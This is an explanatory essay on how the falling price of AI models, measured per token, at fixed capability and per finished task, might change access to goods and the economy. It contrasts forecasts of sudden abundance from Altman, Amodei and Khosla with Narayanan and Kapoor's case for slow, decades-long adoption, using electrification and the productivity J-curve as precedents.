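# Gradual or sudden: how the falling cost of artificial intelligence changes society

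## What is getting cheaper, and what "gradual" and "sudden" mean

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models that write, program, translate and reason through problems. By some measures, the price of a given level of work from these models has fallen several-fold a year. People who accept this still disagree about what will follow. Some expect nearly everyone to be able to afford expert medical advice or private tuition within a few years. Others expect decades of slow adjustment, and still others expect a shock to employment that no government has prepared for. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, but some of it comes from vocabulary, because "the cost of intelligence" can refer to three different quantities and people use "sudden" in at least three senses.

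### Tokens, inference and frontier models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Building the model is training; running the trained model to get answers or work from it is inference. A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over all later use, whereas every use of inference costs something again, as the research group Epoch AI observes in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*

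Developers who build on these models mostly pay by the token. OpenAI charges one rate for input tokens (what the user supplies), a lower rate for cached input (text the model has recently processed and can reuse) and a higher rate for output. In late 2026, the rates for its model GPT-6 Astra were $10, $1 and $50 per million tokens, respectively. At those rates, a request with 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output costs $1.50, or 60 cents if all the input comes from the cache.

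Since September 2024 developers have also sold reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The buyer pays for these "thinking" tokens as output, usually without seeing them. On many tasks accuracy improves with longer reasoning, so quality now depends partly on how much the buyer spends on each question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation, the buyer can set that model to one of five levels of effort, from "low" to "max".

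A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. A current example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A million tokens of input cost $8 and a million of output cost $40, both a fifth less than Anthropic charged for the version before it.

### Three costs of intelligence

The list price per token, the figure on a seller's price page, can change abruptly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80% about a month after announcing the model (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The average price that customers pay per token also depends on which models they choose. Two such averages fell by about half during 2026, which Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, attributes partly to price cuts and partly to firms moving to cheaper models and reusing more cached text. Neither the list price nor the average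 price measures the seller's own costs. Rents for the specialised chips that run the models rose in 2026 while token prices fell (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*).

The price at fixed capability is the lowest price of a stated level of performance on a given date. Researchers measure it by choosing a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and tracking the cheapest way to reach that score from month to month. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, call this the "price of thought". In one case, the cost of reaching a given score on a PhD-level science exam was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and fell to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months. Tracking the price of a single model would miss most of such a fall. New models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models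 they surpass, so capability gets cheaper mainly because better models arrive. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

The cost per finished task is everything a buyer spends to get one acceptable piece of work: the tokens, the failed attempts, and the time people spend waiting for the result and checking it. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) estimates part of this human cost by valuing the user's waiting time at the American mean hourly wage of $33.54 and adding it to the token bill.

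An invented example shows how these costs can diverge. An insurance firm uses AI to write reports on claims, and an employee paid $30 an hour checks each one. Last year the firm bought a one-page summary of each claim. This year the token price is 80% lower, but the firm has moved to a system that reads the whole file, reasons at length and takes an average of two attempts per report.

| | Summary, last year | Full review, this year | Summary, this year |
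|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 600,000 | 50,000 |
| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Token bill | $0.50 | $2.40 | $0.10 |
| Checking | 6 minutes, $3.00 | 8 minutes, $4.00 | 6 minutes, $3.00 |
| Cost per finished report | $3.50 | $6.40 | $3.10 |

The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the firm's cost per report has risen by 83%. Whether this means AI has become more expensive depends on whether the firm needed the fuller report. If it had kept to the summary, its token bill would have fallen by 80%, which is the fall in price at fixed capability. The cost of the finished report would have fallen by only 11%, because the employee's six minutes would have cost the same as before.

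Real data show the same pattern. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance was falling five- to tenfold a year, while the bill for running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. The trend towards agents, systems that carry out a job in many steps, also pushes the bill up. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks consume about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning task, and that the runs that use the most tokens are not reliably the most successful.

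A model with a lower list price can cost more to use, even on the same task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks, and in 21.8% of their comparisons the model with the lower list price cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more across all the tasks. The difference came mostly from thinking tokens. On one competition problem, both models found the right answer, but Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000 thinking tokens and GPT-5.2 used a few hundred. Chen and colleagues compare this to hourly billing, where a worker with a higher rate may finish sooner and charge less. Similarly, the developer Simon Willison quotes a finding by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that GPT-6 Astra costs about the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks,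 although its list price is higher.

AI sellers have noticed that their customers care about the price of completed work. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in September 2026 that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

### AI as cheap prediction

Economists had a framework for thinking about cheap AI before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *Prediction Machines* (2018), by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, treats AI as a fall in the price of one input, prediction. The book defines prediction broadly as using available information to fill in missing information, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent or how a sentence should read in another language. In *A.I economics*, Agrawal compares AI to semiconductors, whose history an engineer describes as a growing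 number of transistors on a chip and an economist describes as a drop in the cost of arithmetic.

When an input gets cheaper, the goods that rely on it cost less to produce and people find more uses for it. Its complements, the things used alongside it, become more valuable. The three economists say the main complement to prediction is judgment, which means deciding what a prediction is worth and what to do about it. In the insurance example, the complement is the employee's checking, which makes up 86% of the cost of last year's summary and 97% of the cost of the same summary this year. Its share rises as the AI part gets cheaper because the cost of checking has not changed.

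The framework is becoming outdated in one respect. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as able to work on ambiguous problems for days and to verify its own work, which includes much of what the economists had reserved for human judgment. If models also take over the checking, the complement gets cheaper too, and the 11% saving in the example could become much larger. But the basic question of what else the finished good needs once one input has become cheap still applies to any AI system.

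### Three meanings of "sudden"

A change can be sudden in three senses. It can be fast in calendar time, making a large difference within months or a few years. It can be discontinuous, departing so sharply from the earlier trend that a forecast based on that trend would have been badly wrong. Or it can move faster than institutions can respond, for example before a school can rewrite its curriculum or a parliament can pass a law. "Gradual" has three corresponding meanings, so two people who disagree about whether AI is changing society gradually may both be right if they are using different meanings.

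A smooth trend can be sudden both in calendar time and for institutions. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. That curve has no jumps, and anyone could forecast next year's price by extending it. Yet if a law takes two years to draft and pass, the price when it takes effect is 1/169 of the price when drafting began. This conclusion depends heavily on the measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts list prices for the capability of the models on sale and estimates a fall of about 40% a year, with wide uncertainty. At that rate, the price after two years is still 36% of what it was, and legislators could reasonably just monitor the change.

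Official statistics, like other institutions, take time to adapt. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks software prices by following each product from month to month, without adjusting for quality. Applied to AI models, that kind of method shows prices falling 7% a year and misses most of the decline that Zhu finds. A government that relied on it would conclude that prices were falling gradually when buyers were seeing them fall fast.

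Discontinuity is harder to define because it depends on the timescale. In Zhu's index, half of the fall over a year and a half came in two months of 2025, because prices drop when new models enter. These drops are abrupt in monthly data but may look like a steady decline over several years. A trend can also change slope without jumping. The capability index in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The index did not leap on any single date, but a forecast based on the older slope would now be far too low.

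Gradual causes can also have sudden effects. Suppose the insurance firm can hire a person to write the full review for $5. The firm has no financial reason to switch to AI while the AI version costs $5.20, but once the price falls to $4.80, it has a reason to switch every report at once. This is a threshold effect, a large change in behaviour when a gradually changing quantity passes a certain level. Conversely, a sudden jump in capability doesn't always require institutions to respond. For example, legislatures wouldn't need to act if a chess program became twice as good overnight.

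### From capability to adaptation

Several steps separate a cheaper model from a changed society. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides them into four stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on work with Sayash Kapoor. First, researchers develop a capability, such as the language model itself, and measure it with benchmarks. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor, and studies can test whether people work better with it. The third stage is early adoption, when individuals build simple apps with AI, for example, and surveys can track this use. In the last stage, adaptation, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology, and the effects appear in economic indicators. Economists call the spread of a technology through adoption and adaptation "diffusion".

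Progress at one link is weak evidence of progress at the next. A model that passes the bar exam has shown a capability, but, as Narayanan remarks, a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions. The costs described above also belong to different links. The price at fixed capability concerns the model, while the cost per finished task depends on the product and its users. Measures of adoption also conflict. In August and September 2026, American businesses used more tokens while their spending on them stayed flat.

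Governments can influence how fast AI spreads and how it affects society. In *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue that rules on privacy, trade and liability affect how AI spreads, and that labour and antitrust policy affect its consequences for jobs, inequality and competition.

A person can therefore consistently expect fast change at one stage and slow change at another. Narayanan predicts that generative AI will come to mediate most knowledge work, but that its transformative effects will unfold over decades because each stage has its own speed limits. Someone else might expect products to improve slowly for years, and then whole professions to change within months once the products are reliable enough.

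### Four positions and four questions

Some people think falling prices will soon make important goods, such as expert advice, affordable for nearly everyone. Others are more cautious and think capability may advance quickly while work, organisations and law take decades to adapt. A third group thinks the changes will look small one at a time but add up to a very different society. The most alarmed expect an abrupt disruption that workers, firms and governments cannot keep up with.

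They disagree about how fast the price of AI is falling, and by which measure. They also disagree about whether a cheaper model makes the finished good cheap or whether the good's other inputs keep its price high. A third disagreement is about how quickly people and firms change what they do when a cheaper method becomes available. The fourth is about whether societies renegotiate the social contract (their rules on work, taxes, welfare and rights) step by step or all at once.

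## The case for sudden access to important goods

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made an early version of this case in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Moore's law is the observation that, for decades, computer chips became about twice as powerful for the same price every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years. At that rate, a price falls to 1/32 of its starting level in a decade and to less than a thousandth in two decades.

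Altman argues that labour is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain. A family that buys a new house pays for the builders' time and for timber and cement, whose prices cover the wages of loggers, drivers and factory workers. If machines did the work at every level, the savings would accumulate along the chain. His example is a house that robots build on land the owner already has, from materials they mine and refine on the site with solar power. Building it would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would fall too once robots made other robots. For services, he imagined AI doctors that diagnose illness better than any human and AI teachers that can tell exactly what a student has misunderstood.

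Altman expected power to shift from workers to the owners of capital, and wrote that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. He proposed an American Equity Fund, which would collect 2.5% a year of the value of large companies and privately held land and share it among all adults. He estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade, and that cheaper goods would let that money buy much more than it could in 2021.

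### From cheap intelligence to cheap goods

*Three Observations*, a short essay Altman published in February 2025, makes three claims about the economics of AI. The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If a developer gains one step by going from $10 million to $100 million, the next step takes $1 billion and the one after that $10 billion. Altman's evidence is the scaling laws, regularities that researchers have found between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into it. These make progress predictable, but increasingly expensive.

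His claim about prices offsets this. He writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. As evidence, he cites the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold yearly decline would have produced a drop of only about 32-fold over those eighteen months, and other estimates of the rate vary widely. If the tenfold rate holds, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost $10 in two years.

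Altman's remaining claim is that when intelligence rises in equal steps, its value to society grows super-exponentially. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

Altman argues that investment keeps adding capabilities at the frontier, and that falling prices then bring each one within reach of ordinary buyers. He expects the prices of many goods to fall dramatically in the end, because the costs of intelligence and energy currently hold back much of the economy. He hopes that by 2035 anyone will be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had together in 2025.

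He makes an exception for luxury goods and a few resources in limited supply, such as land, whose prices he thinks may rise even more dramatically. People who save money on everything else can bid more for things nobody can make more of. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists land, energy, physical resources and human time as things that stay scarce.

Altman has become more cautious about housing. In 2021 he listed it first among the goods that might halve in price every two years. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that housing looked "super hard" and that AI had no direct way to make it cheaper soon. He still expected food to be cheaper within a decade and bet that people would spend less on health care. Cowen expected them to spend more on health care because they would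 live longer and buy more new treatments.

Altman writes in *Three Observations*, "The world will not change all at once; it never does," and he returns to this theme in *The Gentle Singularity*. In his account, however, access to a particular good can change suddenly.

### How a steady fall in price produces a jump in access

Suppose a second opinion on a difficult diagnosis costs $1,000 for the expert's work, plus $20 for things that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as a blood test. AI takes over the expert's work, and the cost of that work falls tenfold a year. The seller charges exactly what the service costs.

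People differ in the most they would pay. Suppose these limits follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, with a median of $50 and a standard deviation (sigma) of 1 on the logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of people would then have limits between $18 and $136. The share who would buy at a price P is 1 − Φ(ln(P/50)), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its middle.

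| Year | Expert part | Total price | Share who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,020 | 0.1% |
| 1 | $100 | $120 | 19% |
| 2 | $10 | $30 | 70% |
| 3 | $1 | $21 | 81% |
| 4 | $0.10 | $20.10 | 82% |

The expert part of the price falls by the same proportion every year, but access rises unevenly. A year before the table begins, the service would have cost $10,020, and fewer than one person in ten million could have bought it. The first tenfold fall in the expert part, from $10,000 to $1,000, helps almost nobody because the price is still above nearly everyone's limit. The next two falls bring the price below most people's limits, and access rises from 0.1% to 70%. After that, little of the price is left to cut. Someone who counted only customers would see almost no change for years, then a rapid rise and a plateau, and might think the technology had improved suddenly in year 1.

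The rush is more abrupt when the price falls fast relative to the spread in people's limits. In the example, the highest limit among the middle two-thirds of people is about seven times the lowest, so a cost that falls tenfold a year passes through that range quickly. If the expert part of the cost fell by 40% a year instead, the rate Zhu estimates for list prices, access would take about nine years to reach 70%. The service would eventually reach the same people, but medical schools and regulators would have much longer to prepare.

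*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar calculation using an intermediate rate, with costs falling fourfold each year. An AI workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Wide access to today's most expensive AI work therefore doesn't require a tenfold yearly fall, although access within two or three years might require one.

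When Cowen asked whether people would reject fusion power because it is nuclear, Altman said that adoption might be hard at the same price as natural gas but would happen very fast at a tenth of the price. He didn't know where the threshold was. A low enough price may therefore persuade people who are reluctant to use a good, as well as reach people who couldn't afford it before.

### Cures, doctors and tutors

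Some of the most important goods don't exist yet. Nobody can get a cure for Alzheimer's disease at any price until someone invents one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes mainly about such goods in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He assumes "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that it could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. By then, most cancers might be gone, doctors might be able to prevent Alzheimer's, and the human lifespan might be on its way to doubling.

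Amodei bases this guess on how biology has advanced. He attributes more than half of its progress to roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. And since most discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them in parallel. This is evidence that ingenuity is scarce in biology, but it doesn't establish a tenfold increase, and Amodei says his predictions could easily be wrong.

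He also explains why progress wouldn't be faster. Cells and animals can only grow so fast, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Some fields lack data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits restrict what people will do or allow, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. Amodei is therefore very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, though he expects it to find ways around many of these limits over time.

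Clinical trials look like the most obvious obstacle. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. He thinks the process could take about a year per drug, but only if AI produced drugs with similarly large effects.

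Amodei is less confident about who would get the cures. He thinks it reasonable that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but only with a huge effort from governments and charities. Income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If people's limits in the worked example were lower in the same proportion, the median limit would be $1.33, and only about 0.3% of people could buy the second opinion at $21. A local provider would have lower costs, but many patients would still need someone else to pay. Amodei is most hopeful about interventions that are easy to distribute, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine.

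Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and the first institutional investor in OpenAI, predicts in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024) that medical expertise for everyone and tutors for every child will be nearly free. He reasons that training a human doctor takes years and each doctor can see only so many patients, whereas another copy of an AI doctor needs only computing power. "If you can generate a billion doctors overnight, each becomes nearly free," he says in Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla's AI Vision*.

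The case is strongest for people who have no doctor, since their alternative to an AI is often no advice at all. Khosla cites an old finding from The Lancet that better primary care could prevent 63% of child deaths in the 42 countries where 90% of such deaths occur. But advice alone wouldn't save these children, because vaccines, drugs and clean water would still have to reach them.

Khosla's figures imply a slower change than his slogans do. He calculates that a million American doctors earning $300,000 each cost $300 billion a year, and expects that sum to buy ten times as many services in 10 to 20 years. The price per service would then fall by between 11% and 21% a year, compared with the 90% a year that Altman claims for AI. Quartz reports that Khosla has also said near-free doctors are possible within 10 to 15 years, but that full adoption could take 20 to 25. That would still be fast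 for health systems, but it would not take anyone by surprise.

In March 2026, Khosla predicted that $10,000 would buy more in 2040 than $100,000 does now, and that health care would be nearly free except for procedures such as heart surgery (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*). He had earlier expected only a fivefold gain in purchasing power by 2050. Like Altman and Amodei, he stands to profit if people believe such forecasts.

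### Which premises carry the weight

The argument that cheap models will lead to wide access to a good depends on four premises: intelligence is the good's main cost, sellers pass on their savings, buyers trust the result, and the law allows it.

The argument covers only goods that fit the cost premise. In the example, if the other costs were $200 instead of $20, access would stop at 8%, however cheap the expert part became. The premise fits tutoring, legal drafting and much medical advice, but not heart surgery. Altman tries to extend it to physical goods with his example of a robot-built house, but making robots cheap is a separate achievement from making language models cheap, and the example leaves out the price of land.

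Even when intelligence is the main cost, the level a buyer needs may depend on how much their rivals use. *From AGI to ASI* makes an exception for competitive situations such as cyber-defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. Lawsuits may work the same way. Khosla promises every citizen a lawyer, but a tenant with a cheap AI lawyer gains less if the landlord can afford a much better one.

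The table also assumes that the seller charges no more than the service costs, which requires strong competition. If a single company controlled the service and charged everyone the same price, it would make the most profit by charging about $98 once its cost had fallen to $21, and only 25% of people could buy instead of 81%. Altman told Cowen that he expects competition to cut margins sharply "on most goods and services". That is plausible for tutoring or general medical advice, which rival models can supply, but less so for the cures Amodei describes, because a patent gives the inventor of a new drug a temporary monopoly. Amodei replies that markets usually make valuable technologies cheap over time, as happened with mobile phones, but the timing would then depend on when the patent expires.

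Distrust seems to be a weaker obstacle to AI advice than it was a few years ago. In 2021 Altman predicted that computer programs would give medical advice within five years. In early 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on users' medical records and data from wearable devices. OpenAI's latest models perform at the level of an attending physician, a fully qualified hospital doctor, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*. Altman concedes that many people will want a human doctor even when the AI is better, but he argues that they reveal their trust by how much they talk to AI. Talking to a chatbot is weaker evidence of trust than acting on its advice. But buyers need less trust when the price is low, so a patient who would never replace her doctor might still pay $21 for a second opinion.

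The law may be the hardest obstacle for the goods that best fit the argument. The investor Marc Andreessen, a technology optimist, argued that regulation makes innovation "virtually forbidden" in education, health care and housing (Fortune, 2023). He expected televisions and software to keep getting cheaper, but not college degrees. An AI tutor can teach a student chemistry for almost nothing, but if employers want a degree, she still has to pay a university authorized to award one. Khosla expects countries to differ. He imagines that he could get better care in a village in India than from a primary care doctor at Stanford, because established providers in India would resist less.

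Legal barriers can also make the jump in access larger. If a government banned the AI second opinion until year 3 of the example, access would stay at 0.1% and then rise to 81% as soon as the ban ended. When Elon Musk predicted in July 2026 that money would not matter by 2036, Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

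The case for sudden access to advice and tutoring depends mostly on the law and, to a lesser degree, on trust, because the expertise is already cheap and several companies sell it. For new medicines, the case depends more on research, manufacturing and patents. For housing, the premise about cost fails unless robots become cheap and land is available.

### What "super-exponential value" could mean

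If each equal step in intelligence doubles its value to society, that value grows exponentially. Growth is super-exponential if the multiplier keeps rising, for example from two to four to eight over three successive steps.

The distinction matters because, under Altman's logarithmic rule, each step takes ten times the resources of the one before. If each step only doubles the value, six steps multiply the resources by a million and the value by 64, and investors should stop long before then. If the steps instead multiply the value by 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, its total increase is about 2.1 million times, more than the increase in resources. Value per dollar falls during the first three steps and then rises. Investors who expect this pattern have a reason to keep investing while the returns look poor.

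*Three Observations* contains no evidence for the claim. Altman supports the logarithmic rule with scaling laws and the price claim with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but he gives no measure of value and no example of it growing this way. The claim is also hard to test because stretching or compressing the units of intelligence can turn an exponential curve into a super-exponential one. If intelligence is defined as the logarithm of resources, the claim could in principle be tested by checking whether, across several generations of models, value grows by an ever larger factor for each tenfold increase in resources. Growing investment wouldn't confirm the claim, since it shows only what investors expect.

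On a more modest reading, value jumps when AI becomes reliable enough to do a whole job. An agent that can work alone for a week can replace a contractor, while one that needs constant supervision only saves some time. In March 2026, Altman said that AI had crossed a threshold into "major economic utility" within the previous few months, and that people would soon trust agents with tasks lasting weeks (Fortune, 2026). Such thresholds could make value rise very steeply for a while, but the rise would slow once AI had taken over most of the work it could do.

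Amodei's view is nearly the opposite of Altman's. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" will limit the effect, because experiments, data and institutions become the scarce inputs. Both can be right if Altman is describing fields where intelligence is still scarce and Amodei what happens once it is plentiful. But then value can't grow super-exponentially everywhere and indefinitely.

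Near-free tutoring and medical advice don't depend on the claim, because existing models can already do much of the work and only have to become cheaper and more widely available. The cures Amodei describes do depend on further gains in intelligence bringing high returns, but only in biology and only for another decade.

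## The case for slow adoption and adaptation

Amodei expects experiments, data and institutions to slow down even a very capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, base a whole forecast on such limits. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that most of the economy uses and that keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades.

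The central claim of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Several slow steps separate development from deployment, and each gives people a chance to shape the result. Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean small or predictable. They note that chatbots that feed their users' delusions surprised most observers, while the AI-driven election manipulation that many had predicted had not materialised.

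### A speed limit at each stage

The steps are the four stages introduced earlier: inventing a method, turning it into a product, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and the law.

Invention is slower than the volume of research suggests, because researchers crowd around popular ideas. For decades most of them neglected neural networks, the method behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Slow invention is the least important limit in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since they think the effects of AI would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

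Product development is slow when developers can learn only from real use and mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, or even each firm.

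In 2025 the essay cited unreliable agents as another example of the gap between a capable model and a useful product. That gap has since narrowed. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92 in fees. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. The price also left out the human work of preparing the prompt. But they accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

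Early adoption depends on how quickly people learn. OpenAI's reasoning models had been on sale for nearly a year before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, yet hardly anyone used them. GPT-5 automatically selected when to reason at length, and the use of reasoning rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a success of product design. It also shows that when habit appears to be slowing adoption, adoption can speed up quickly once a company removes the need to learn anything.

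Adaptation requires many people to change together, and often new rules. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the problems this causes are plain. Nobody can say when an institution will reform, whereas individual habits change slowly but predictably.

Adaptation is slowest where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for such caution is that complex models can fail in ways their makers don't notice. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed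 antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the model was using information from after the diagnosis.

### Why faster progress would not remove the limits

Many readers warmed to the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was a mistake, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. They wrote that, for the same reason, a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view.

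A low price makes a product easy to try, but people still have to change how they work. The essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%, but they were expensive, and most people who used AI did so rarely. AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, which raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125% to 0.875%. Those figures imply that AI made each assisted hour about 25% more productive, but the overall gain was small because AI assisted with so few hours.

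The essay also argues that automation changes which work is valuable. Once machines do a task, its price tends to fall and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI. So they doubt that a large part of the economy will be automated all at once, even if AI eventually does everything people do today.

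Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI, would not remove the constraints that lie outside the AI. If an AI redesigned itself overnight into a far better chemist, patients would still have to take its drug for long enough to show whether it worked. An AI economist would still have to wait for the results of a new tax. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such self-improvement might speed up the invention of methods without limit, but they think AI's role in research is more likely to keep growing gradually. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, though their main argument doesn't depend on that judgement.

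Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of these limits are external "and should be", so their forecast is partly a recommendation. They describe a world in which regulators keep demanding evidence and societies refuse to let AI developers experiment freely on people. A government that feared falling behind a rival could drop those requirements. Adaptation would then be faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and probably more dangerous.

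### Why factories took decades to gain from electric motors

Their main historical evidence comes from the economist Paul David, who published *The Dynamo and the Computer* in 1990. At the time, economists were puzzled that companies had bought so many computers with so little effect on productivity. David pointed out that electricity had followed the same course. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for machinery in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

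In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, the building had to be strong enough to hold the shaft, and a repair to the shaft could stop everything. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, belts and building, and they gained little.

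The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people. Engineers worked this out by trial and error, one industry at a time.

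Cost as well as ignorance caused the delay. An owner with a sound steam-powered factory often had no financial reason to tear it down, so the new design spread first where companies were building new plants anyway. Electricity from central stations also had to become cheaper. Productivity growth in American manufacturing did not accelerate until the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. If AI follows the same course, people may see little change for years and then a great deal in a short time.

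### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why a new technology can appear to lower productivity in official statistics before it appears to raise it. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to invest in things like new procedures, retrained staff and reorganised data. Statisticians count the hours that go into this work but mostly don't count what it produces, because firms use the results themselves instead of selling them.

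Suppose the insurance firm from the earlier example has 100 employees who write claims reports, and assigns 15 of them to redesign the process around AI.

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Employees writing reports | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| Reports per week | 1,000 | 850 | 1,300 |
| Reports per employee | 10 | 8.5 | 13 |

Measured productivity falls by 15% and then rises by 53%, in the shape of a J. Both figures are misleading, because the statistics omit the value of what the 15 employees produce during the redesign. Part of the later gain is a return on that work, but it looks as if the firm is getting more from the same resources. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after correcting for unmeasured investments of this kind related to computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher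 than the official figures showed.

Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence either that AI is failing or that a boom is coming, since a firm that wasted two years on a useless redesign would show the same dip as one whose redesign eventually succeeds. Counting the firms that are redesigning their work would be more informative.

### Point solutions and redesigned systems

In *Power and Prediction* (2022), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish two ways to use AI. A point solution improves one step of a process without changing the others, as when a factory owner replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. A system solution also changes the other steps so that they make full use of the improvement. Point solutions are quick to install because nobody else has to agree to them, but the economists expect most of the value to come from system solutions.

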